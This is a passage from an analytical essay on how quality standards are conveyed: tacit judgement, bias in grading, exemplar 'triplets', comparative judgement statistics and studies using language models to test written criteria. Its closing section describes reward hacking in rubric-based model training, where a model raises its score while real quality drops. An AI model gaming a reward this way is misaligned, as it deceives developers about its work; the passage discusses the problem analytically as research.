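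Assessors appear to share at least some sense of quality. Even with borderline essays, the psychologists agreed that B was one of the better ones and A one of the worse. When assessors do disagree, it doesn't always mean that one of them is mistaken. SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), from a British association for university teaching staff, describes journal reviewers who read the same article under the same published criteria. One praises it, another firmly opposes it on completely different grounds, and a third takes another view, so the editor has to make her own judgement. Each reviewer may be right about the property she noticed, but they disagree about which property should decide the matter.

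The evidence suggests a mixture of individual and shared standards, with the shared ones mostly among people who regularly compare cases. Sadler's opening premise is therefore safer as a claim about individuals and close colleagues than about a whole profession. His term "guild knowledge" fits a team that marks together better than it fits 24 people who have never met. But the assessors' disagreement doesn't strengthen the case for written criteria, because they disagreed just as much when they scored a single property that they all called "argument".

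It also matters less to someone with one client. A consultant who writes for the charity has to satisfy its director, whatever directors elsewhere would think of the report. The director needs to apply the same standard from one report to the next, but nobody else has to share it unless she wants a colleague to judge reports in her place.

### Bias and arbitrary authority

Someone who judges work by a standard she can't state has a good deal of power. If a director dislikes a consultant, she can reject all his reports by saying they don't hang together, and he has no stated standard to appeal to. Students whose parents went to university may also find it easier than other students to guess what "a sophisticated argument" means. Fairness is one of the main reasons institutions adopted written criteria. *Beyond Fairness and Consistency in Grading* (2020) quotes the writing researcher Bob Broad,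 who gives "legitimacy, affordability, and accountability" as the reasons for using rubrics to grade.

For *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation* (2020), David Quinn asked 1,549 American teachers to grade the same piece of a child's writing, with small changes that suggested either a Black or a white author. Teachers gave the supposedly Black author lower ratings on a vague scale, which asked whether the writing was at the level expected for the child's school year. When they used a rubric with clearer criteria, Quinn found no evidence of bias.

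The vague scale came with no examples of work at the expected level, so it differs from what Sadler recommends. But it left teachers to supply the level from their own experience, which he says assessors always have to do. If so, prejudice can enter through the gap he identifies in written standards. The result gives the director a reason to keep written criteria even if they don't fully describe what she wants.

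Susan Orr, who worked on *Mark my words* with Bloxham, has defended connoisseurship against the charge that it is elitist and arbitrary. For *We kind of try to merge our own experience* (Orr, 2010), she interviewed twelve fine art lecturers at six English universities about how they assess students' work. They found it very hard to explain, and many of their sentences trailed off. One lecturer tried to describe a quality he valued but gave up, saying he "can't quite work out how to say it". Another recalled that he and a colleague had wept at a student's show, and doubted whether anyone could write criteria for that.

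Fine art lecturers commonly mark together in the studio, in front of the work. They told Orr that they argue until they reach a mark everyone can accept, and one said that if they get stuck, they check the work against the course's written outcomes. Orr argues that this makes their judgement rigorous, although it remains subjective. Unlike a visitor, who can say "I like that one" and leave it there, a lecturer has to explain her judgement to colleagues who know the field and can tell her she is wrong. Over the years, these arguments shape what all of them see. On this view, the group shares the standard, and any member can contest it.

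Orr rejects mysterious or unaccountable assessment, but she also points out that writing criteria down doesn't make them neutral. People with a particular education and taste write them, so the criteria can favour students from similar backgrounds.

Her conclusion goes further than her evidence supports. As she acknowledges, interviews show how lecturers describe their marking, which may differ from what they do, and she didn't compare any marks. Group discussion can correct one lecturer's odd taste but not a prejudice that everyone in the studio shares, which it may even strengthen. A junior lecturer may also give way to a senior one, and the student, who has the most at stake, isn't present.

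Fear of appeals can make this worse. One of the lecturers said that staff daren't mention subjectivity when they discuss marks, because a student might appeal. A rule meant to protect students can therefore keep the actual reasons for a mark out of the record. Bloxham thinks universities should stop letting students believe that every piece of work has one correct mark, to within a percentage point, and that lecturers can find it. She would tell students that grading depends on interpreting criteria that assessors often understand only tacitly. That would be more honest, but it wouldn't give a student with a bad mark any new way to challenge it.

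Written rules can help here even where they fail to set a level of quality, because it is much easier to say which reasons are illegitimate than to say what good work is. The director can have someone remove the consultants' names before she reads their reports, promise to give her reasons in writing and tie each one to a passage, and ask a reader from outside the charity to look at anything she rejects. These measures won't teach a consultant to write a coherent report. But if she writes that the costings on page nine assume a shelter that opens all year, he can use page nine to show her that she has misread it.

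## How a standard is shown with examples and comparisons

The consultant can easily check the director's remark about page nine because he has the page in front of him. Sadler eventually proposed conveying standards in the same way. Assessors would write their reasons about one actual piece of work and keep them with the work.

### From exemplars to triplets

In 1989 Sadler thought a verbal description with exemplars was a "practical and efficient" way to make a standard available to students. By 2014 he no longer believed this combination could keep a standard constant.

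Sadler objected that the reader has to interpret twice. Suppose the director writes "the recommendation is well supported" and attaches a report she accepted. A consultant must first work out how the attached report is well supported, then decide whether his own is well supported in the same way. Her sentence fits thousands of reports, so it can't describe the attached one exactly, and it may omit whatever persuaded her to accept it. Sadler also thought readers would concentrate on the description, because it is concrete, and lose sight of the standard it was meant to represent.

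A triplet consists of a piece of work, the grade it received and the reasons for that grade. Assessors first agree on the grade of an actual piece of work, and only then explain it, in whatever words suit that piece. The director's triplet for a shelter report might look like this:

- **Work:** the whole report, which recommends a winter shelter.
- **Grade:** accepted, but only just.
- **Reasons:** "The recommendation is well supported. Nightly counts from two nearby towns (page 6) both show that demand halves after March. The staffing estimate (page 8) is thin, but the winter option would still be the cheapest if staff cost a fifth more."

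She has to include the whole report because an extract would hide how the parts fit together. Sadler adds that people need to know what task the author was given and under what conditions. A report may be weak because of a confusing brief or a two-day deadline.

Readers need the grade to know how to take the example. If the grade left out "only just", a consultant might treat this report as the director's ideal and copy its thin staffing estimate.

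The reasons show what she means by "well supported" and "thin". In a general description, "well supported" could refer to anything from a newspaper article to a ten-year study. Here it refers to the counts on page 6, which a consultant can check to see how much support she meant. Sadler thinks that even words like "flair" and "flow" become usable when they describe a particular piece that the reader can see. Assessors can also explain why breaking a rule made a piece better. They mention a property only if it stood out and affected the grade, so nobody has to go through fifty criteria.

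However, the reasons show what "well supported" means only in this report. The next consultant may have one count from his own town and three from a distant city, and he must decide whether that evidence is as good. A triplet therefore changes his question from "is this well supported?" to "is this at least as well supported as that?", which helps only if people answer the second question more consistently than the first.

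Triplets also depend on the written reason being the real one, and the director may accept a report for one reason but write down another that sounds better. Assessors need to agree on the grade before they explain it, which the psychologists in Bloxham's study of 24 assessors would have found hard. Sadler proposed triplets but did not test them against ordinary exemplars, so their advantage has not been demonstrated.

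### Why one example isn't enough

Wittgenstein found no single feature that all games have in common. Board games resemble card games in some ways and ball games in others, as members of a family may share a nose or a walk without all sharing any one trait. He called this family resemblance, and Sadler thinks pieces of work at the same level are related in this way.

Suppose the director has accepted four reports. The strengths she values are local evidence, a clear argument, realistic costings and inventive options. Each report has three of these but lacks a different one, so no strength appears in all four. A consultant who sees only the report without inventive options may conclude that the other three strengths are compulsory and that inventive options don't matter. If he sees all four reports, he can tell that both conclusions are wrong.

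The director could state this pattern as "any three of these four", so a written rule can capture a family resemblance. Such a rule fails only when nobody can list the strengths in advance, or when too many combinations work.

Teachers sometimes worry that students will copy exemplars. Sadler answered in 1989 that showing several exemplars for each standard guards against this, and that students who do copy may still learn from it. In 2014 he was more concerned that a general description with exemplars attached could make assessors less open to a new kind of good work, such as a shelter report that makes its whole case through annotated maps.

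### Which examples to keep

Sadler compares triplets to satellite positioning signals. Each one gives partial information about a standard that nobody can observe directly, and several together locate it. A full set for every grade would be a large archive, so he recommends starting with the boundary between pass and fail, where he expects triplets to help most, and then covering the level needed for the highest grade. Experienced assessors can work out the grades in between. They would judge most work without consulting the archive and check against it occasionally, because a standard kept only in memory shifts.

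Examples near the boundary also show more precisely where it lies. Suppose the director could score every report from 0 to 100. If she shows a consultant an accepted report at 90 and a rejected one at 20, the boundary could lie anywhere in a range of 70 points. An accepted report at 58 and a rejected one at 52 narrow that range to 6. But she is also most likely to change her mind about reports this close to the boundary, so she should judge them more than once, some weeks apart, before she uses them to instruct anyone.

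Sadler finds a precedent in biology. Biologists long tried to define groups of organisms by features that every member shared, but living things were too varied. They made more progress by keeping selected specimens with detailed descriptions and relying on trained people to recognise resemblances. This precedent supports keeping an actual object together with a description of it, but gives less support to using examples to mark a level. In modern practice, a type specimen settles which species a name belongs to. It doesn't have to be typical, and it doesn't show where the species ends, whereas a triplet at the pass boundary has to show where passing work ends.

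### Choosing between two works

The main argument for asking comparative questions comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people are inconsistent when they judge one thing by itself and much more consistent when they compare two. Jones and Davies (2023) illustrate this with weights in *Comparative judgement in education research*. People's guesses at an object's weight vary, but they agree about which of two objects is heavier. Comparing also removes differences in severity, since a lenient marker and a strict one can still pick the same essay as the better of two.

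In comparative judgement, each judge sees two works and answers one short question, such as which is the better writing. Judges usually get no rubric or training. In education, researchers first used the method to compare the difficulty of exam papers, with judges meeting in person to read scripts on paper. Software now sends pairs to judges online, which makes it practical to rank hundreds of works.

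Nobody has to compare every pair. A set of 100 works contains 4,950 possible pairs, but a common guideline is to collect ten comparisons for every work, or 1,000 in all. A statistical model then turns the choices into a score for each work. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If works A and B have scores *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub>, and *d* is the difference *v*<sub>A</sub> − *v*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a judge prefers A is

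P(A beats B) = *e*<sup>*d*</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>*d*</sup>)

When the scores are equal, *d* is 0 and the probability is one half. To estimate *d* from results, one can turn the formula round. If A wins a proportion *p* of its comparisons with B, then

*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

These scores show only which works are better than others. To find out whether a work is good enough, researchers add works with known grades. Jones and Davies describe a project in New Zealand that included official examples from the grade boundaries, and one in English primary schools that included graded work from earlier rounds. The director could use her boundary triplets in the same way.

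Suppose the director has one reference report that only just passes and another that only just earns a merit. Twelve judges compare a new report with each of them. Nine prefer the new report to the pass reference, so the odds are 9 to 3 and the new report lies ln 3, or about 1.10, above that reference. Four prefer it to the merit reference, so the odds are 4 to 8 and it lies ln 2, or about 0.69, below that one. The new report therefore passes without a merit, and the two references should be about 1.79 apart. The model implies that the merit reference would beat the pass reference in six comparisons out of seven, which the director can check.

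Twelve comparisons leave a wide margin of error. A report exactly as good as the pass reference would still win nine or more of them about 7 per cent of the time. The standard error of a score is

SE = 1 / √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the comparisons)

which is 1 / √(12 × 0.75 × 0.25), or 0.67, for the comparison with the pass reference. A range of about two standard errors either side runs from 0.2 below that reference to 2.4 above it. If earlier work has already established that the references are 1.79 apart, the judges' 24 choices can be combined. The standard error falls to 0.45 and the range becomes 0.2 to 2.0 above the pass reference. The new report is then very likely to deserve a pass, but a merit is still possible.

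The director can't get the same result by making all the comparisons herself, because she would remember her earlier choices. If she works alone, she would do better to compare the new report once with each of several references near the boundary. Her verdict would then rest on a set of examples, as Sadler wanted.

### How reliable the scores are

Researchers use two main measures of reliability. Scale separation reliability estimates how much of the spread in the scores reflects real differences between works, as opposed to error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 and a typical standard error of 0.75, it is

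(2.5² − 0.75²) / 2.5² = 0.91

To estimate split-halves reliability, researchers divide the judges into two groups at random, calculate scores from each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. They repeat this, often 100 times, and take the median or mean correlation.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated both reliability measures from the original data of 101 judging sessions. The median was 0.91 for scale separation and 0.79 for split halves. Scale separation reached the usual reliability threshold of 0.70 in 95 per cent of the sessions, while split halves reached it in 67 per cent. Split halves somewhat underestimates reliability because each half has only half the data. A standard correction, 2*ρ* / (1 + *ρ*), raises 0.79 to 0.88, although Kinnear and colleagues caution that its rationale doesn't strictly apply here.

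Advice about how many comparisons to collect is confusing because writers count them in two ways. Each comparison involves two works, so if researchers collect ten comparisons per work, each work appears in twenty. Kinnear and colleagues consider this generally sufficient and advise aiming for a scale separation reliability of 0.8. They also summarise an earlier review of 49 assessments that related the number of appearances to reliability. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends about twice as many comparisons as they do, based on simulations in which the true scores were known.

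| Basis of the advice | Appearances per work | Comparisons for 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier review, for a reliability of 0.70 | 10 to 14 | 500 to 700 |
| Kinnear and colleagues, general advice | 20 | 1,000 |
| Earlier review, for a reliability of 0.90 | 26 to 37 | 1,300 to 1,850 |
| Simulations in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* | 41 | 2,050 |

Some published reliability figures are too high. To save time, some researchers use adaptive pairing, where a program chooses each new pair based on earlier results. Among sessions with similar numbers of comparisons, Kinnear and colleagues found an average scale separation reliability of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. One likely reason is that a work that wins its first comparisons by luck is then compared mainly with other early winners, so it has few chances to lose to weaker works. According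 to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, the measure can also overstate reliability when judges apply different standards.

More comparisons can't produce a shared standard where none exists. In three of the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed, members of the public compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons, but reliability stayed below 0.8, probably because people like different things.

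These results may seem to contradict Bloxham's finding that experienced assessors hardly agreed, but the two kinds of figure measure different things. Her assessors each worked alone on essays of nearly equal quality. Comparative judgement pools many judges, and it is most reliable when the works vary a lot. Pooling has a large effect. Suppose that 22 people, the median number of judges in the 101 sessions, each score every work, and that any two people's scores correlate at only 0.25. If they split into two groups of 11 and average their scores, the averages correlate at

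(11 × 0.25) / (1 + 10 × 0.25) ≈ 0.79

A reliability of 0.79 for two groups is possible even when individual judges agree quite weakly. The method can produce a stable collective ranking even if no single judge could reliably reproduce it.

It is unclear whether comparison itself contributes much to the apparent advantage of comparative judgement. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (2025) quotes a 2018 claim by Benton and Gallacher that the method's statistics explain much of this advantage. They had applied similar statistics to ordinary marks from essays that several people had marked. The 2025 paper reanalyses published comparative judgement studies using raw scores instead of scores from a statistical model. Reliability or validity got worse in about a fifth of them. The model therefore helps sometimes, but in most studies the judges' choices were good enough without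 it. That doesn't show that choosing between two essays works better than having the same number of people mark them. A fair test would give both methods the same judges, essays and amount of time.

### What the judges are agreeing on

Agreement between judges can reflect something other than quality. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) describes an experiment at Cambridge University Press & Assessment with exam scripts in physical education. Volunteers copied out each script in two versions that differed in one respect. The second version had more legible handwriting for ten scripts, better spelling, punctuation and grammar for another ten, and a tidier appearance for a third ten. For the last ten, it had blanks in place of some wrong answers. None of these changes should have raised a script's mark, and a blank earned zero just as a wrong answer did. Ten experienced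 examiners, who did not know about the changes, then ranked scripts in packs of four. No examiner saw both versions of any script.

| Change to the script | Effect on score | Approximate effect in marks out of 60 | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks instead of wrong answers | −1.04 | −5 | 0.026 |
| Easier handwriting | +0.93 | +5 | 0.054 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | +1 | 0.444 |
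| Tidier appearance | +0.19 | +1 | 0.776 |

The effect of the blanks is fairly convincing, especially as an earlier experiment had a similar result. The handwriting result is borderline, and with only ten scripts for each change, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. The ranking's reliability was 0.8, so the usual check would not have revealed a problem. If most examiners dislike blanks, they agree more, which raises the reliability.

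Asking judges what they looked at doesn't settle whether superficial features influenced them. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* summarises pilot exercises in which judges seldom mentioned such features. But two of the Cambridge examiners recognised handwriting as a possible problem, and one said they had tried to ignore it. The pilot judges also worked mainly question by question, gave more weight to questions that carried more marks, and relied on the mark scheme. This is much closer to analytic marking than the idea of judging the work as a whole suggests, at least for exams made up of separate questions.

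Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, object to the idea that comparative judgement is valid simply because experts do the comparing. They also think its advocates have treated the underlying psychology superficially. The Cambridge result supports their first objection, since all ten judges were experienced examiners of the subject.

Jones and Davies respond to a related complaint, that the method is opaque because it leaves no record of why one work was judged better. They argue that a rubric can threaten validity too, if it captures the letter of an idea but misses its spirit. They add that judges can write comments, and that researchers can test whether scores measure what they should. In one such test, students' mathematics grades predicted their scores on an open-ended mathematics task, but their English grades didn't, which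 suggests that the judges weren't simply rewarding fluent writing.

This is a good defence of the scores as research data, but it is less help to a consultant who wants to know why his report lost nine of its twelve comparisons. He needs reasons that refer to his own report, and a score doesn't contain any. Comparisons can help to establish where a report stands, while the written reasons in a triplet explain why it stands there.

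### Finding what matters in an example

If an accepted report and a rejected one differ in ten ways, any one or any combination of those differences could explain the verdicts, which makes 1,023 possible explanations. A newcomer will probably pick the most visible one. Attaching reasons to each report narrows the possibilities, and so does showing more examples.

The most direct remedy is a pair of examples that differ in only one respect. Sadler doubted in 1989 that anyone could make such pairs for works of art or literature, because their properties always come mixed together. The Cambridge volunteers made them for handwriting, and the director could make one for her winter report by changing only the costings. Coherence is much harder to isolate, because rearranging a report to make it less coherent also changes its emphasis, its pace and perhaps its argument. Careful editing can therefore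 isolate some properties, but often not the ones that people find hardest to describe.

Examples also require a reader who can see differences in quality. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* recounts a study by Davies, Alcock and Jones in which expert mathematicians and educated people from outside mathematics compared written explanations of what mathematicians mean by proof. The outsiders' choices didn't produce a reliable ranking and agreed only modestly with the mathematicians'. Both groups had the same explanations and the same simple question, but the outsiders lacked the knowledge to tell which explanation was better. Someone who has never seen a council turn down a proposal might likewise be unable to judge the reports in the director's folder.

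Sadler recommended using other students' work for the shared judging through which novices acquire this ability, partly because it contains a wide range of faults and partly because students are less defensive about it than about their own. Art and drama students already get some of this practice in studios and theatres, where they see each other's work and hear the teacher's comments. Students who write essays at home may never see a better essay on the same question. Sadler found it ironic that experts were advised to give assessors sample essays for each level when nobody thought students generally needed them.

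People can recognise good work without being able to produce it. Sadler wrote that students also need a stock of ways to improve their work, because in complex tasks, knowing how a draft falls short of the standard isn't enough to know how to fix it. A consultant may see that the accepted report is more coherent than his own and still not know whether to reorder the options, cut a section or collect more evidence.

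## How much of a preference can be written down: measurements with AI models

Examples are worth collecting only if they carry something that a good written description leaves out. Nobody could measure this by hand on a large scale, because it would mean writing hundreds of criteria for one kind of work and applying each to thousands of texts. Language models can do both. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, used them to test how accurately written criteria predict people's choices, compared with a model that learns from the choices directly.

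The researchers gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts and arranged them into 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: mathematics, coding, law, academic papers, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgements were choices people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, which articles an editor put on the homepage, and how many Reddit readers voted for a story. Most of the 317 million come from totals of votes, likes and follows, and only about 16 million are individually recorded decisions. The comparisons between domains use only the 28 tasks that had a usable model of every kind.

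### Three ways to predict a choice

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors:

1. A set of programs, each of which computes something definite about a text, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
2. Programs together with written criteria. A language model reads the text and scores it on each criterion, for instance "airtight steps, no hidden assumptions" for an answer to a mathematical question.
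3. A language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained on the texts and people's choices. It could also use the criterion scores, but it was free to pick up anything else in the text that helped.

In the first two, another model combines the scores using weights fitted to past choices, unlike the weights in a typical rubric.

They measured success by AUC. If one takes a text that people chose and another that they didn't, the AUC is the probability that the predictor scores the chosen one higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The articulability gap is the AUC of the trained model minus the AUC of the written criteria. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they also calculated the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture. If *A* is the AUC of the written criteria and *F* is that of the trained model, the share is

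(*A* − 0.5) / (*F* − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit stories, the programs scored 0.609, the written criteria 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The written criteria achieved 57 per cent of the trained model's gain over 0.5 (0.165 / 0.292), leaving a gap of 43 per cent.

### Finding criteria and estimating the missing ones

A gap like this would mean little if the criteria were poor. Spangher and colleagues started with 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and added more using four automatic methods. One method gives a language model texts and people's verdicts on them, and has it propose properties that might explain the verdicts. The method then gives the model the cases its criteria got wrong and has it propose more. Another method finds patterns inside a neural network that correlate with people's choices, and uses a language model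 to describe each pattern in words. The researchers also rewrote the instructions for each criterion until doing so stopped helping.

To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology. If most of the animals in today's traps are species that nobody has caught before, many species must remain uncaught. Let *G* be the AUC that the last round of searching added, and *μ* the proportion of its proposals that were new. The criteria still unfound should then add at most about

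*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

Suppose the last round added 0.004. If 40 per cent of its proposals were new, the limit on further gain is about 0.003, and more searching is hardly worthwhile. If 90 per cent were new, the limit is 0.036. Spangher and colleagues tested the formula by pretending they had stopped seven of their searches earlier. At all 30 stopping points, the later gain stayed within the limit.

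The formula assumes that a search finds criteria roughly in order of importance, and Sadler's sampling argument gives some reason to doubt this. A property that rarely matters barely changes the AUC, so a search may end before anyone proposes it, even if many such properties together decide a lot of verdicts. The test with earlier stopping points can't rule this out, because it counts only criteria that the same methods later found. Also, only ten tasks have a limit, and it was large in some of them.

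### Results in seven domains

The shares in this table follow from the AUC values that Spangher and colleagues give for each task.

| Domain | Tasks | Median share that written criteria capture | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
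| Creative writing | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Academic papers | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

Written criteria do better here than one might expect from Sadler's argument. In five of the seven domains, they typically capture at least 85 per cent of what the trained model can predict. They still fall short of the model in nearly every task, including coding and mathematics tasks, where people often assume that a program can check everything that matters.

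In their introduction, Spangher and colleagues group humour with the two domains where written criteria do worst, but they remark in a footnote that jokes can be explained in words. The task results support the footnote, since humour's median share is 85 per cent, at the top of the range they give for that group. The confusion probably arises because programs do badly with jokes, capturing a median of only 30 per cent. It is hard to write a program that detects "misdirection", but a language model that has read many jokes can recognise it from the word alone.

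The 27 per cent in creative writing comes from posts that moderators removed from four forums about books and fiction. The written criteria reached an AUC of 0.606 on all four forums pooled, but 0.837 on one forum alone. Part of the apparent gap therefore came from pooling forums with different standards. Spangher and colleagues looked for the same effect in eight tasks, including the Reddit stories, by fitting separate criteria to subfields, but this didn't close the gap there.

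Written criteria captured the most when experts picked a few winners from a pool, and the least when a crowd voted. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64 per cent of what could be predicted about which papers a conference singled out, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. Across the 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society rather than to any one person.

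That reading is possible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. The number of judges was one of roughly forty properties they screened, and they warn that no single result would remain statistically significant after correcting for that many tests. Crowd votes also depend heavily on what people happened to see. If a story does well because it appeared early on a busy day, its success isn't evidence that anyone holds a standard, tacit or explicit.

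### Other explanations for the gap

The written criteria may have been adequate but poorly applied by the language model. A human expert might apply "rhythm holds" much better. Spangher and colleagues compared judge models from several developers and estimated that an ideal one would raise the AUC by at most 0.031, though they had to extrapolate that figure from existing models. Better instructions for each judge raised the AUC by as much as 0.05, which is nearly half of the gap for paper acceptance. They acknowledge that no domain expert wrote a rubric for the study.

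The criteria could also have been sound but badly combined. To test this, Spangher and colleagues tried several kinds of model that can handle interactions between criteria, but none predicted better. They also tried to reconstruct the trained model's scores from the criteria and only partly succeeded, so the scores evidently depended on something in the texts that the criteria didn't cover.

This something may have been popularity or circumstance, which is harder to rule out. A model that learns from citation counts may learn which topics are fashionable. Spangher and colleagues listed features of this sort for thirteen tasks, such as length, topic and year, and removed from the trained model's scores whatever those features could predict. After this correction, the trained model still beat the written criteria in only three tasks, and in one of those the difference was within the noise.

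The paper calls the other ten tasks uninformative and doesn't count them as evidence against a gap, because the correction also removes some real quality. A longer story, for example, may be better partly because it has room to develop. This is a fair point, but it leaves the size of the gap quite uncertain. If only the trained model's score is corrected, the written criteria's share rises from 57 to 70 per cent for stories and from 58 to 82 per cent for citations.

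These checks weaken the result for academic papers, the domain with the largest median gap. For acceptance, the corrected model scores slightly below the written criteria. For the papers that conferences singled out, the estimated value of criteria not yet found is large enough to close the gap. For citations, a gap remains after the correction, but unfound criteria might account for it. I think the votes on Reddit stories are the best evidence in the study. The trained model still reaches about 0.74 there after correction, while the written criteria level off at 0.67 however many are added.

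Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any of this is tacit knowledge. They define the gap as what their trained model predicted and their criteria didn't, and they argue by ruling out other causes of it. The trained model is also an incomplete measure of human taste. When they split each paper's reviewers into two random halves, one half's average recommendation predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the trained model. The table therefore gives shares of what one fairly small model could learn, and people may respond to much that neither the model nor the criteria detect.

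Two annotators also looked at texts that the trained model rated highly but that did not score highly on the criteria. They mostly named clear writing, a twist or a new idea, and often found it difficult to describe these properties further. This fits Sadler's point about wording better than his point about omissions, since "clear writing" already appears in many rubrics.

### Choosing by written criteria

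A gap in prediction matters in practice if it changes which work gets chosen. Spangher and colleagues tested this in 16 tasks where people had picked from a group, such as several answers to one question. In 13 of them, the trained model's top-ranked item matched the human choice more often than the written criteria's did. In the citation task, when only one of the two matched the human choice, it was the trained model's more than four times out of five.

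They then ran a similar comparison on texts written mostly by language models. For each prompt, both predictors ranked the same pool of candidates. On average, the trained model's top choice was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, and the criteria's top choice was at about the 60th percentile of the trained model's. In one pool of 22 stories about a necromancer, the criteria ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice first. It had full marks for escalation and payoff and zero on both criteria for voice. The trained model's top choice was a quiet first-person account with the opposite scores. Each predictor ranked the other's top choice around tenth.

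Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by written criteria loses the unwritten part of people's preference, while selecting with the trained model keeps most of what the criteria measure. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good when people aim at it. The evidence for their conclusion is weak. No humans judged the generated texts, so it isn't known which necromancer story readers would have preferred. The trained model also had the criterion scores among its inputs, which alone would produce some of the asymmetry. Nobody trained a writing model on either ranking, which would have been the direct test.

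### Guidance that experts had not articulated

The gap concerns criteria that a large automatic search did not find. An expert may leave out much more in an interview, including things she could have said. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied this with mathematics tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

Cho and colleagues used an earlier collection of 700 online tutoring conversations with primary-school children. Each ends with a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The researchers who built the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors and distilled their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the best the experts could articulate. They then gave 320 of the conversations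 to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps of guidance, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking questions that lead the pupil to find the error.

In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes under different guidance. In the second, people who had never tutored mathematics each replied to five mistakes. Cho and colleagues recruited 100 of these novices for each of five conditions and kept a total of 456, between 85 and 99 per condition. In both studies, GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first it also scored how human they sounded.

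GPT-4o's own replies scored 0.246 points higher with the guidance from conversations than with the experts' three steps. For novices, the difference was 0.517 points. On the same mistakes, novices with no guidance scored 0.843 points below the experts, and novices with the experts' steps scored 0.429 points below. Novices with the guidance from conversations matched the experts to within the margin of error.

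All the novices saw the same three example conversations with expert replies. Those given no guidance to explain the examples did 0.932 points worse than the group with the best guidance. The three examples clearly taught people less on their own than with well-chosen guidance.

A few details weaken the claim in the paper's title. The guidance from conversations beat the experts' steps mainly on caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. About 60 per cent of the replies from novices with the best guidance opened with something like "Great job". Cho and colleagues also tested generic tips on correcting students, taken from two American colleges' websites, with GPT-4o but not with novices. Overall, the guidance from conversations was not significantly better than either set of tips. It scored higher on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, but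 one set of tips scored higher on caring.

Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their average ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a rank correlation of 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. GPT-4o's own replies under the best guidance scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' replies, which is odd if the experts' replies represent the standard that the guidance is meant to capture. The scale may reward encouragement more than the experts thought these pupils needed, and nobody measured whether any pupil learned more.

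The conversations still seem to have helped. When GPT-4o wrote guidance without seeing any, the replies were no better than those from the experts' three steps. Showing it only one to three conversations gave lower and less stable scores than showing it many. The method also needs a capable model. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, the experts' steps worked better than anything the model extracted.

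An expert's failure to say something is poor evidence that nobody can say it. The tutors acknowledged pupils' efforts in their replies, but in the interviews this was one option in a long list. It was what Collins calls relational knowledge, and anyone who read enough of the replies could have written it down. Spangher and colleagues found a bigger effect of the same kind in a comedy programme's choice of the best jokes on a theme. Their initial criteria predicted the staff's picks barely better than chance, at 0.529. Criteria that language models derived from the picks scored 0.703, close to the trained model's 0.732.

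The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. Cho and colleagues show that studying what experts do can work better than asking them. Spangher and colleagues had already allowed for that, since many of their criteria came from a language model that read people's choices. If criteria found this way still fail to predict some choices, that is better evidence that part of a preference is hard to write down than experts' inability to explain their judgments.

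### Training a model on a rubric

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models as well as to test them. The model being trained writes a response, a second model marks each criterion as met or not, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

This type of training used to depend on tasks with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a passing test. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that developers have used rubrics to extend it to medicine, science, the humanities and the work of AI agents. The paper also cites evidence that a model's improvement by its own grading may not show up under a stronger grader, and it describes resistance to gaming as underexplored.

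The reward is the weighted sum that Sadler criticised, and it has the same fault. Suppose the shelter director gives a weight of 4 to costings that match the recommendation and 1 to each of six easier requirements. A report that meets the first requirement and two of the others scores 0.6, and so does a report with mismatched costings that meets all six easier ones. A marker who adds up scores this way might occasionally overrate a report, but a model in training can try thousands of responses and settle into whichever way of earning the reward is easiest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this reward hacking, meaning that the score goes up while the quality it stands for goes down. One remedy it considers is to group criteria so that all must be met before any counts, which is the conjunctive rule Sadler suspected markers of using.

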